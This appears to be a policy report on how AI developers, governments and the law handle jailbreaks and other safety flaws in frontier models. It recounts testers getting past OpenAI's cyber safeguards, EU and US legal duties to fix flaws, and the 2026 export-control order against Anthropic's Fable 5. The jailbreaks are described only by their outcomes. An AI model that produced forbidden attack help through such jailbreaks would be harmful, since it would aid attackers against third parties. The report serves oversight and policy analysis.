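OpenAI released two models in early 2026 after testers had found universal jailbreaks in their safeguards. One was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February. Its testers came from outside government. They used earlier GPT-5.2 models as stand-ins and tried to get past a monitor that reads conversations and blocks dangerous help with hacking. The *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card reports that they spent 1,375 hours and submitted 21 jailbreaks. Six worked on all six test requests, and 14 more worked on at least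 four.

OpenAI launched the model anyway, writing that the jailbreaks "are not blocking and will be remediated". It meant that they didn't have to delay the release, given the kind of jailbreaks they were and the other safeguards that backed up the monitor. For example, OpenAI was counting suspicious activity on each account and could require heavy users of risky functions to prove their identity. Relying on layered safeguards in this way is defensible, but OpenAI alone made the decision. The jailbreaks were potentially serious because the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached "High", the second-highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework.

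The other model was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April and in which UK AISI had found the six-hour jailbreak described earlier. The jailbreak produced forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but that "a configuration issue in the version provided" left UK AISI "unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". OpenAI said it remained committed to working with UK AISI, but it didn't explain the issue or give a date for another test.

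Other outside testers had also attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak OpenAI had verified from those campaigns. This is useful evidence, but those attacks were different from UK AISI's, whose testers had just beaten the safeguards in less than a working day.

GPT-5.5's abilities made the missing check more important. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. UK AISI judged that the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended networks without human help once it had access. It also noted that the simulation lacked many of the defences found on real networks. The model failed a separate test on an industrial control system. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5's cyber capability as High, one level below Critical.

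Repeating a known attack on a correctly configured version would probably have taken days, not months. If so, waiting would have done OpenAI and its users little harm compared with most delays, though the company may have had commercial reasons not to move the date. In its favour, OpenAI disclosed the problem in the card it published at launch, so customers could learn that an expert had defeated the safeguards and that nobody independent had confirmed the repair.

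### What the public record leaves out

Developers fixed conventional flaws quickly. OpenAI repaired the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities in a day, and it could close gaps in its moderation by changing the product's configuration. Fixing jailbreaks took repeated rounds of testing or a new design, and some were still unfixed when the companies published their accounts. This fits the laboratory results described earlier.

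Nearly all the detail about these repairs comes from the companies that made them. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute worked with OpenAI and Anthropic and had deep access to their systems, but it refers readers to the companies' own posts for details. UK AISI has published some of its own results, including an evaluation of GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities, and CAISI has published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models.

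None of the accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic describes a government tester asking for a repair and the company refusing. There may have been no refusals, since both companies had good reasons to fix what the institutes found. But the accounts would probably not mention a refusal, because a company has little reason to publicise a flaw that it refused to fix. OpenAI, which decides what is relevant, told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

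Ordinary software has a better record of which flaws were fixed because the people who find flaws keep records, as well as the vendors. Project Zero, for example, published the number of flaws it had reported that vendors declined to fix. CAISI and UK AISI could publish similar totals without describing any attack, although a company that disliked its total could stop inviting them to test its systems.

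Some secrecy is justified because a detailed description of a working jailbreak would help attackers. OpenAI left information out of its public account of GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards for that reason. But the risk of helping attackers doesn't explain why a company would keep secret how many flaws it declined to fix or whether anyone outside the company had checked its repairs.

### The case for keeping testing voluntary

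The main argument for voluntary testing is that testers find more when the developer trusts them. Anthropic gave what it called "trusted government red-teamers" a list of its safeguards' known weaknesses, which would be extremely useful to an attacker and embarrassing to the company if it became public. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI as the tests progressed. A company that expected testers to use such material to block a launch might hand over only what the law required. OpenAI also argues that continuing collaboration can achieve more than a single evaluation before release, and the repeated rounds of work on its biological safeguards support this.

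A law could require some of this access, the way the FDA requires medical device makers to submit security documents. Compelling a company's engineers to be candid and helpful in daily conversations would be much harder.

Developers can also stop giving voluntary access. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI could still test the model later, but by then Anthropic could no longer change the safeguards before anyone used them.

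Companies have their own reasons to take part in testing. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) quotes Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck, who thinks participation signals responsibility and stimulates demand for security products. SecureWorld adds that companies that volunteer for testing help define what counts as safe AI. These incentives make developers less likely to abandon testing altogether, but they are a poor guarantee that a developer will act on an unwelcome finding just before an important launch.

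### The case for mandatory review

By early May 2026 the White House was considering mandatory review before release, prompted largely by Anthropic's Mythos, which could make complex cyberattacks easier and quicker. According to the broadcaster CNA, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the administration on 11 May, proposing that the government examine new models from large developers for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons development. A company would have to pass this review to be eligible for government contracts. CAISI would lead the work on the requirements, and Congress would create a permanent office in the Commerce Department to enforce them.

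The proposal covers companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI products and services. This would spare small developers the expense. Their models may be easier to jailbreak, but they are usually less capable, so most of them probably add less risk.

The main weakness of the voluntary agreements is that a developer can receive a serious finding and launch anyway. Mandatory review addresses this. The threat of losing contracts would give testers some leverage, much as FedRAMP's rules put pressure on cloud companies.

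A review that companies can fail needs a pass mark, and setting the right one is the hardest part of the proposal. A requirement that no jailbreak exist would fail every system that UK AISI has tested. Failing a model for its capabilities alone would also be a mistake, because defenders want models that are good at finding vulnerabilities. Reviewers would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate for the people who would have access, a judgement that developers now make for themselves. Diana Kelley, head of information security at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that a review should follow clear, consistent frameworks and avoid becoming "a bottleneck or a checkbox exercise".

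CAISI may also be too weak for the job. It has no permanent legal standing, and in 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the post after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk that March, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A government in such a dispute could misuse the power to fail a company's model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal for a permanent office created by Congress would help if the law also set the criteria and gave companies a way to appeal. Anthropic's agreement with CAISI continued despite the dispute, which suggests that voluntary testing is fairly robust to political disputes, at least in the United States.

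Nobody yet knows whether developers would become less open if testers could block their contracts. A more modest rule could leave access voluntary but require any developer that accepts government testing to publish, for each serious finding, whether it fixed the flaw, who retested the fix, and its reasons if it declined. The developer could withhold technical details for as long as they would help attackers. Some companies might accept less testing as a result, but a duty to report is less threatening than a review they could fail. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to announce when UK AISI received a working configuration of GPT-5.5 and whether the six-hour jailbreak still worked.

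## Legal duties to fix in Europe and the United States, 2024 to 2026

Legislators have begun to limit developers' freedom to release a model with a known flaw, but most of the new AI laws require companies to publish safety plans and report accidents, not to fix flaws. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers software and connected devices in general, comes closest to requiring companies to fix flaws before sale.

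### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Act covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer may put such a product on the market only "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", meaning those that an adversary could effectively use under practical conditions. A manufacturer therefore has to deal with an exploitable flaw that a tester reported a week before launch, but it doesn't have to find every flaw before launch or repair one that can be exploited only in a laboratory.

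As an exception, a company may release unfinished software for a limited testing period, with a visible notice that the software doesn't comply and is available only for testing. An AI developer could use this exception for a short preview, but probably not for a "beta" version that it sells for years.

After launch, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities "without delay", in proportion to the risk, and normally supply security updates for free. This duty lasts at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. The Act doesn't define "without delay" in days, so manufacturers and regulators may well disagree about what it requires. If a manufacturer has reason to believe that its product doesn't meet the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the product.

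The manufacturer judges severity first, and for ordinary products it can also certify its own compliance. Stricter procedures apply to products such as operating systems and password managers. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, says a product's security must be appropriate to its risks, regardless of the company's own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. In the worked example earlier, the developer left a flaw in place because the repair would have cost it more than it saved. That calculation would be no defence under the guidance, but the guidance isn't legally binding and a court could read the Act differently.

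National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a product presents a significant cybersecurity risk, it must evaluate the product. If the product doesn't comply, the authority must tell the manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall it within a reasonable period. If the manufacturer doesn't do enough in that time, the authority must restrict or remove the product. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. An authority can even require action on a product that complies with the Act but still endangers, for example, people's health or essential services. The maximum fine for breaking the main requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

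Flaws that nobody can remove, such as prompt injection, are the hardest to fit into this scheme. The guidance allows for some remaining risk, although a literal reading of the scheme would bar the sale of any AI agent, because every developer of one knows about prompt injection. If the available measures can't reduce the risk enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. David C similarly suggested that some tasks may not suit a language model. This approach seems sensible because manufacturers don't have to remove a flaw that can't be removed, but they still have to limit the risk it creates.

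Manufacturers still lack detailed technical standards showing how to meet these requirements. In July 2026 the Commission proposed giving the standards bodies two more months to write the standards due that year, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back*. The Act's own dates did not change.

### How far the Act reaches a hosted model

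A model that people use only through a website is probably outside the Act. Orrick reports that the Act covers software only if a company supplies it for users to run themselves, and that software running remotely regularly falls outside the scope. But the Act does cover remote processing that the manufacturer designed, if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. One of the Act's examples is a mobile app that relies on an online service from the same maker. A chatbot's phone app doesn't work without the model, so the model probably comes within the Act as part of the app.

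A developer could therefore owe a repair to someone who uses its chatbot in an app but not to someone who uses the same chatbot in a browser. In practice, a repair would usually help both users, since the same servers handle their requests.

When one company builds an app on another company's hosted model, the model's developer may owe nothing under the Act, even though only the developer can retrain the model. The Act excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the app maker's responsibility. The app maker must still secure its own product and take care that components from other companies don't make it insecure.

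Downloadable weights look more like ordinary software because users run them on their own machines, but the Act defines software as computer code, and it is debatable whether a file of learned numbers qualifies. Even if it does, a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing from them would probably fall outside the Act. If the developer publishes them to attract customers to a paid service, a regulator could treat that as commercial supply.

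Even when the Act covers a model, it may not cover every flaw. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and most of its requirements protect the product's own data and functions. Prompt injection that makes an assistant leak a user's files is clearly a vulnerability in this sense, but a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon is hard to count as one because it doesn't harm the product or its user's data. A jailbreak that produces attack code is between these two cases, and regulators will have to decide whether harm to someone else's computer makes it a vulnerability in the model.

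### Reporting a flaw and telling the component's maker

The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market. Manufacturers must report any actively exploited vulnerability, meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024), an analysis of the Act, compares this category with the "known exploited vulnerabilities" on which CISA bases its orders to federal agencies.

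The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a vulnerability is being actively exploited, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available. It must also inform affected users. If it doesn't do so in time, the national response team that received the report can tell them instead. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the second notice. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the online system that passes these reports to national teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

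The 14 days run from the date of the fix, so they don't limit how long the fix may take. A manufacturer can also know about a dangerous flaw for months without having to report it. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) notes that an unpatched vulnerability doesn't trigger the duty unless there is evidence that someone has exploited it maliciously. It adds that a manufacturer becomes "aware" once it is reasonably certain, after any initial assessment it needs, and that a report from a customer or partner can start that process. Anyone may report a vulnerability to the authorities voluntarily, but the online system doesn't yet accept voluntary reports.

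From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product must also tell whoever makes or maintains the component, and must deal with the vulnerability in its own product. If it writes a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation with the maintainer. These duties would help with disputes like the one over MCP, where several companies separately repaired products that used Anthropic's code.

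The Act wouldn't necessarily have settled that dispute. It doesn't require the maintainer to agree that the behaviour is a flaw, and its main rules generally don't cover free software that earns its maker nothing. An organisation that supports free software intended for commercial use has lighter duties, and authorities can't fine it. Much of the responsibility therefore stays with the companies selling finished products.

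### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with models. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train the model. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must secure the model against theft and report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

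The word "mitigate" in Article 55 gives developers more discretion than "repair" would. The article doesn't require a developer to fix a particular jailbreak if its other safeguards keep the systemic risk low enough, and it doesn't cover flaws too minor to create such a risk. This is reasonable given how jailbreaks work, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, lets the developer decide first whether a model's risks are acceptable. Its safety and security chapter has the developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk, define risk levels and leave a safety margin. The developer releases the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they aren't, it must take appropriate measures, such as further mitigation, restricting the model or withdrawing it. Safeguards must be robust enough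 to withstand pressure such as jailbreaking. If new evidence seriously undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable, it must update the model report it gives the Commission's AI Office.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show how it does so.

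The Commission can overrule a developer's judgement. It can request documents, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, with access to its source code if necessary (European Commission's *Article 92*). If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can ask the developer to mitigate it (European Commission's *Article 93*). Where necessary and appropriate, it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act, these are requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

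These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and no request under Article 93 appears to have become public in the first two months. Officials may still have asked developers for changes, because the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a developer before the Commission makes a request. The Commission can make promises from that dialogue binding. The procedure looks better suited to a persistent disagreement than to an emergency, because requests for mitigation depend on an evaluation and Article 93 sets no timetable.

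The AI Act has a clearer duty to fix for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider that has reason to think such a system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the businesses that use it. Businesses that believe the system presents a risk must inform the provider and stop using it while the risk is addressed. But in July 2026 the EU postponed many of the high-risk duties, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems such as recruitment tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

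The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document a model's capabilities and limitations for businesses that build on it. A business may learn from this documentation that the model is vulnerable to prompt injection, but the requirement doesn't entitle the business to a fix.

### Liability for a missing update in Europe

The EU's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), make some developers pay for harm from flaws they leave in place. The rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected from 9 December in the original text. Member states must put the rules into national law.

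The directive counts software as a product, and its preamble extends this to AI systems and to software people use over the internet. It therefore covers hosted models more clearly than the Cyber Resilience Act does. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

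Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. They can't use this defence if the defect came from "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety" and the product was still within their control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a company that hosts its model clearly has control, and one that sells downloadable weights may too, since it can offer a corrected version.

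The directive doesn't require a developer to write an update, but it makes ignoring a report of a flaw risky. A manufacturer has a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, but that defence is of little use once a partner has described the flaw in an email. The directive has no matching defence for a known flaw that nobody can repair. The developer would have to argue that people aren't entitled to expect a model without the flaw, which is more plausible if the developer clearly warned them about it. However, releasing a better safeguard later doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

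The directive helps claimants because a claim against an AI developer could be difficult to prove. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

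Several companies may be liable for the same damage. If a defective model makes an app unsafe, the victim can claim the full amount from either the app's maker or the model's developer, and the companies can then argue over who should bear it. An app maker can agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from a very small software supplier, but no company can exclude its liability to the victim by contract. A company's liability to the victim is also not reduced if a criminal contributed to the harm.

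The directive's main limit is that only individuals can recover compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A business that loses its customer records in an attack has to rely on other law. In the earlier example, the developer bore a quarter of the harm from its flaw. The directive would raise that share for injuries and household losses, but not for most losses from attacks on companies.

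A developer might also argue that a harmful answer is information, not a product, since the preamble excludes information as such. That argument is probably stronger for a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions than for an agent that deletes someone's photographs.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mostly concerns what developers must publish. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks, including how it reviews its mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model. Before or at release, it must also publish a report on the model that summarises its risk assessments. The law does not set a minimum level of safety for models.

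It does, however, require a large developer to follow its own framework. If the developer promises in its framework to fix every universal jailbreak before release, releasing a model with one would break the law, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may discourage specific promises, since a developer that promises little has little risk of a penalty.

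SB 53's reporting duty rarely applies to a flaw that hasn't yet hurt anyone. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It does not cover a jailbreak found by a tester. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law also excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, a narrow version of the marginal-risk test.

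New York came closer to a duty to fix. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or certain criminal conduct by the model. New York's attorney general, and eventually its courts, would have had to judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough.

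Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, which removed the ban in 2026 and amended the law to resemble California's. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

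Supporters of the original ban had a good argument that a published framework is a weak safeguard if the developer can make it vague. But the ban's "unreasonable risk" standard would have been hard to apply before release. Neither the developer nor the state would have known how many attackers could beat the safeguards, and the bill included no test that a developer could pass in advance.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside audits. An auditor can discover that a company ignored its own procedure for handling jailbreak reports, and may be more willing than the company's staff to say so. But unless the law also requires the developer to fix what the auditor finds, or attaches some other consequence to the finding, the developer can publish an unfavourable audit and keep selling the model.

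California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. The developer of a certified model would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Developers would have had a reason to fix flaws, because they could have lost certification. But they would also have chosen their certifier, and certifiers competing for business might have been lenient.

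| Law or bill | Publish | Report | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Only what the developer's framework promises |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Safety plan | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | No deployment at an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Only what the developer's framework promises |

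### American lawsuits and federal bills

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets victims sue for a violation. They can still sue under a state's ordinary law of negligence or product liability, and a written report that the developer ignored would help them prove that the developer could have foreseen the harm. US law is less settled than European law on whether AI software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide, but only so far as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the distinction.

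In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that would treat AI systems as products nationwide. It would let victims sue developers over defective design or inadequate warnings. Like the European directive, it would work mainly by making developers pay for harm, and would leave decisions about repairs to them.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the same month, would give the government some power to block a release. Developers of the largest models would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and provide information on request. A developer that didn't comply couldn't deploy its model, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day for deploying it anyway.

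As introduced, the bill makes release depend on taking part in the tests, not on passing them, so a developer could cooperate fully, learn that its model had a serious flaw and still launch it. The department would also have to draw up a plan for permanent regulation, but Congress would have to enact it. Neither bill had become law by early October 2026.

Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Courts could strike down these laws, or Congress could override them, but an executive order can't repeal them.

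### A jailbreak reported two days after launch

In a hypothetical case, a large American developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice launches a model in February 2028. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties will apply by then unless the EU postpones them. The developer hosts the model and offers it through a website, its own phone app and a cloud provider. Two days after launch, the cloud provider reports a narrow jailbreak that gets the model to write working attack code for a common type of router. Nobody has seen a criminal use it. The developer calls the flaw minor, claiming that other tools can write the same code.

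| Law | Duty after the report | Who first decides whether the flaw is minor | If the developer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Repair without delay, if the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability in the app | The developer, against the Act's standard | An authority can order correction, withdrawal or recall, and impose a fine |
| EU AI Act | Assess the finding, and mitigate any systemic risk | The developer | The Commission can request mitigation, restriction or recall, and impose a fine |
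| EU product liability directive | None, but liability for some harm if the product is defective | A court, after someone suffers harm | Compensation |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Whatever the developer's framework promises | The developer, under its framework | A civil penalty if it broke its promise |

The developer's reason carries different weight under each law. It may be a good one in California if the attack code is already public in much the same form. It could also help under the AI Act, because a jailbreak that adds little to existing tools is unlikely to create a systemic risk. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the argument would be about whether the flaw belongs to the product. If the same weakness let a stranger take files from the app's users by sending an email, the developer would have to repair it, whatever other hacking tools existed.

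The cloud provider has few rights under these laws. If it had built the model into software it sells, it might have had to report the flaw to the developer and deal with it in its own product. As a reseller of a hosted service, it probably has no such duty. It can alert the AI Office or a national authority, but can't make either act. Its contract may be more useful, especially if it lets the provider stop offering the model until the developer has repaired it.

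Suppose that three weeks later a criminal uses the jailbreak to attack home routers, and several thousand families lose their photographs. The families could claim for their lost data under the European directive, but they would have to link the attack to the model. The cloud provider's report would prove that the developer knew of the flaw. If the jailbreak counted as a vulnerability in the app, the developer would have to send its first warning within 24 hours of becoming reasonably certain of the exploitation. California and New York would probably not require an incident report, because the damage would be far below $1 billion.

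Before the attack, the developer could have left the model unchanged for those three weeks without clearly breaking any of these laws. The Commission could have asked it to restrict the model, but probably not within days. An official who wanted the model offline that week would have needed a different legal power, and in June 2026 the US government used export controls.

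## The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, June 2026

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which kept government testing of AI models voluntary. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a system for examining models with strong cyber abilities. The Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, were to lead the work.

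Section 3(a) of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls for "a classified benchmarking process" to measure models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models cross it and so become "covered frontier models". Under section 3(b), developers may give the government access to these models "for a period of up to 30 days before they plan to release" them to "other trusted partners". That release may come well before the public launch.

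Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes this as an explicit bar on mandatory licensing, but the wording means only that section 3 doesn't create a licensing power. Section 5 preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". The Commerce Department already had authority over exports, so when it later required Anthropic to get a licence, it probably didn't violate the order's text, though it went against the order's spirit.

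The order also doesn't define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and the agencies had until 1 August to finish their work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, there was no threshold, no agreed procedure for access and no rule about flaws found after release.

Nevertheless, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business) cites several sources who said the government had made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new order. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), unnamed officials claim that Anthropic failed to "honor" the order. They may have meant an informal understanding, because the order itself imposed no duty on Anthropic.

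### From the launch to Amazon's warning

Anthropic had kept its first Mythos model from the public in April because the model could find unknown vulnerabilities and combine them into working attacks. It gave access only to selected companies, so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was the first model of this class that anyone could use.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers before the launch, and that they spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. A source close to the company says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic told officials the launch date several times and they didn't object. A person close to the company goes further in a Reuters report, which iTnews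 published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, and says the government approved the release. The Axios source's claim is easier to believe, since no law required approval.

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 soon after it came out and found a way past some of its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, but they don't say on which day.

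On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about the finding as well. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he mentioned it on a previously scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico instead that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). Axios' sources say Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a written report. All three accounts could be partly true if Jassy's remark led officials to ask for more and Amazon then sent the report.

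Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing. But he had led the administration's response to Mythos, largely because of the danger cyberattacks posed to banks, and the new executive order gave his department a leading role. It therefore made sense to warn him about the consequences of a flaw, though he could not test whether the flaw was serious.

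Axios also reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Nobody has publicly named them. According to Fox Business, these companies had also found a workaround, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The companies may have been worried about the same one.

### Friday 12 June

The table gives the day's events in Eastern time. Much of it depends on people who spoke anonymously.

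| Time | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, cyber director Sean Cairncross and others meet to discuss Fable 5 | Unnamed officials, to Politico |
| About noon | Officials first ask to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | A person close to Anthropic, to Politico |
| 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source, to Axios |
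| By about 1:15 pm | Amodei is on the phone with senior officials | A person close to Anthropic, to Politico |
| After that | Amodei takes part in three calls with about six senior officials | Unnamed officials, to Politico |
| 5:21 pm | The export-control directive reaches Anthropic | Anthropic |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |

Bessent, Cairncross and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, were among the officials on the calls. In the officials' account, they urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with the government on the vulnerabilities. Amodei thought there had been a misunderstanding. He defended the safeguards and argued that a specific bypass was much less dangerous than one that removed all of them. He asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

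Officials said Anthropic had told them that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached, which a company spokesperson called "absolutely false". The dispute matters because officials cited Anthropic's manner as a reason for the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

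In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the order applied until further notice, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Bloomberg reported that the letter gave no reason for the restrictions. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The reports could both be right if Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence for it. Anthropic had to infer that the jailbreak had prompted the letter.

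### Why a ban on foreign users shut out Americans

Lutnick's letter didn't forbid Americans to use either model. But it covered foreigners inside the United States as well as people abroad, so Anthropic couldn't comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

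Herrera and Nolan explain that Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality. Many customers also reach the model through another company's product. If a bank in New York used Fable 5 in a tool that its staff share, Anthropic would see the bank's requests without knowing which employees had sent them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the restriction could extend to automated systems that pass requests to the models. The restriction also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom presumably worked on the safeguards that the government wanted repaired.

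Turning both models off for everyone was the only safe way for Anthropic to comply at once. In principle, it could have kept them running for customers who proved that everyone with access was American or a lawful resident. But building a system to check this would have taken far longer than an evening, and a mistake could have been a crime. Officials who understood the deemed-export rule could have foreseen the shutdown, and they had spent the afternoon asking for much the same result.

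### The legal basis

Export law controls who receives goods and knowledge. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that certain transactions now need a licence. These "is-informed" letters take effect without a public rule. Just Security, a legal journal, notes that Commerce has used them fairly regularly for exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model.

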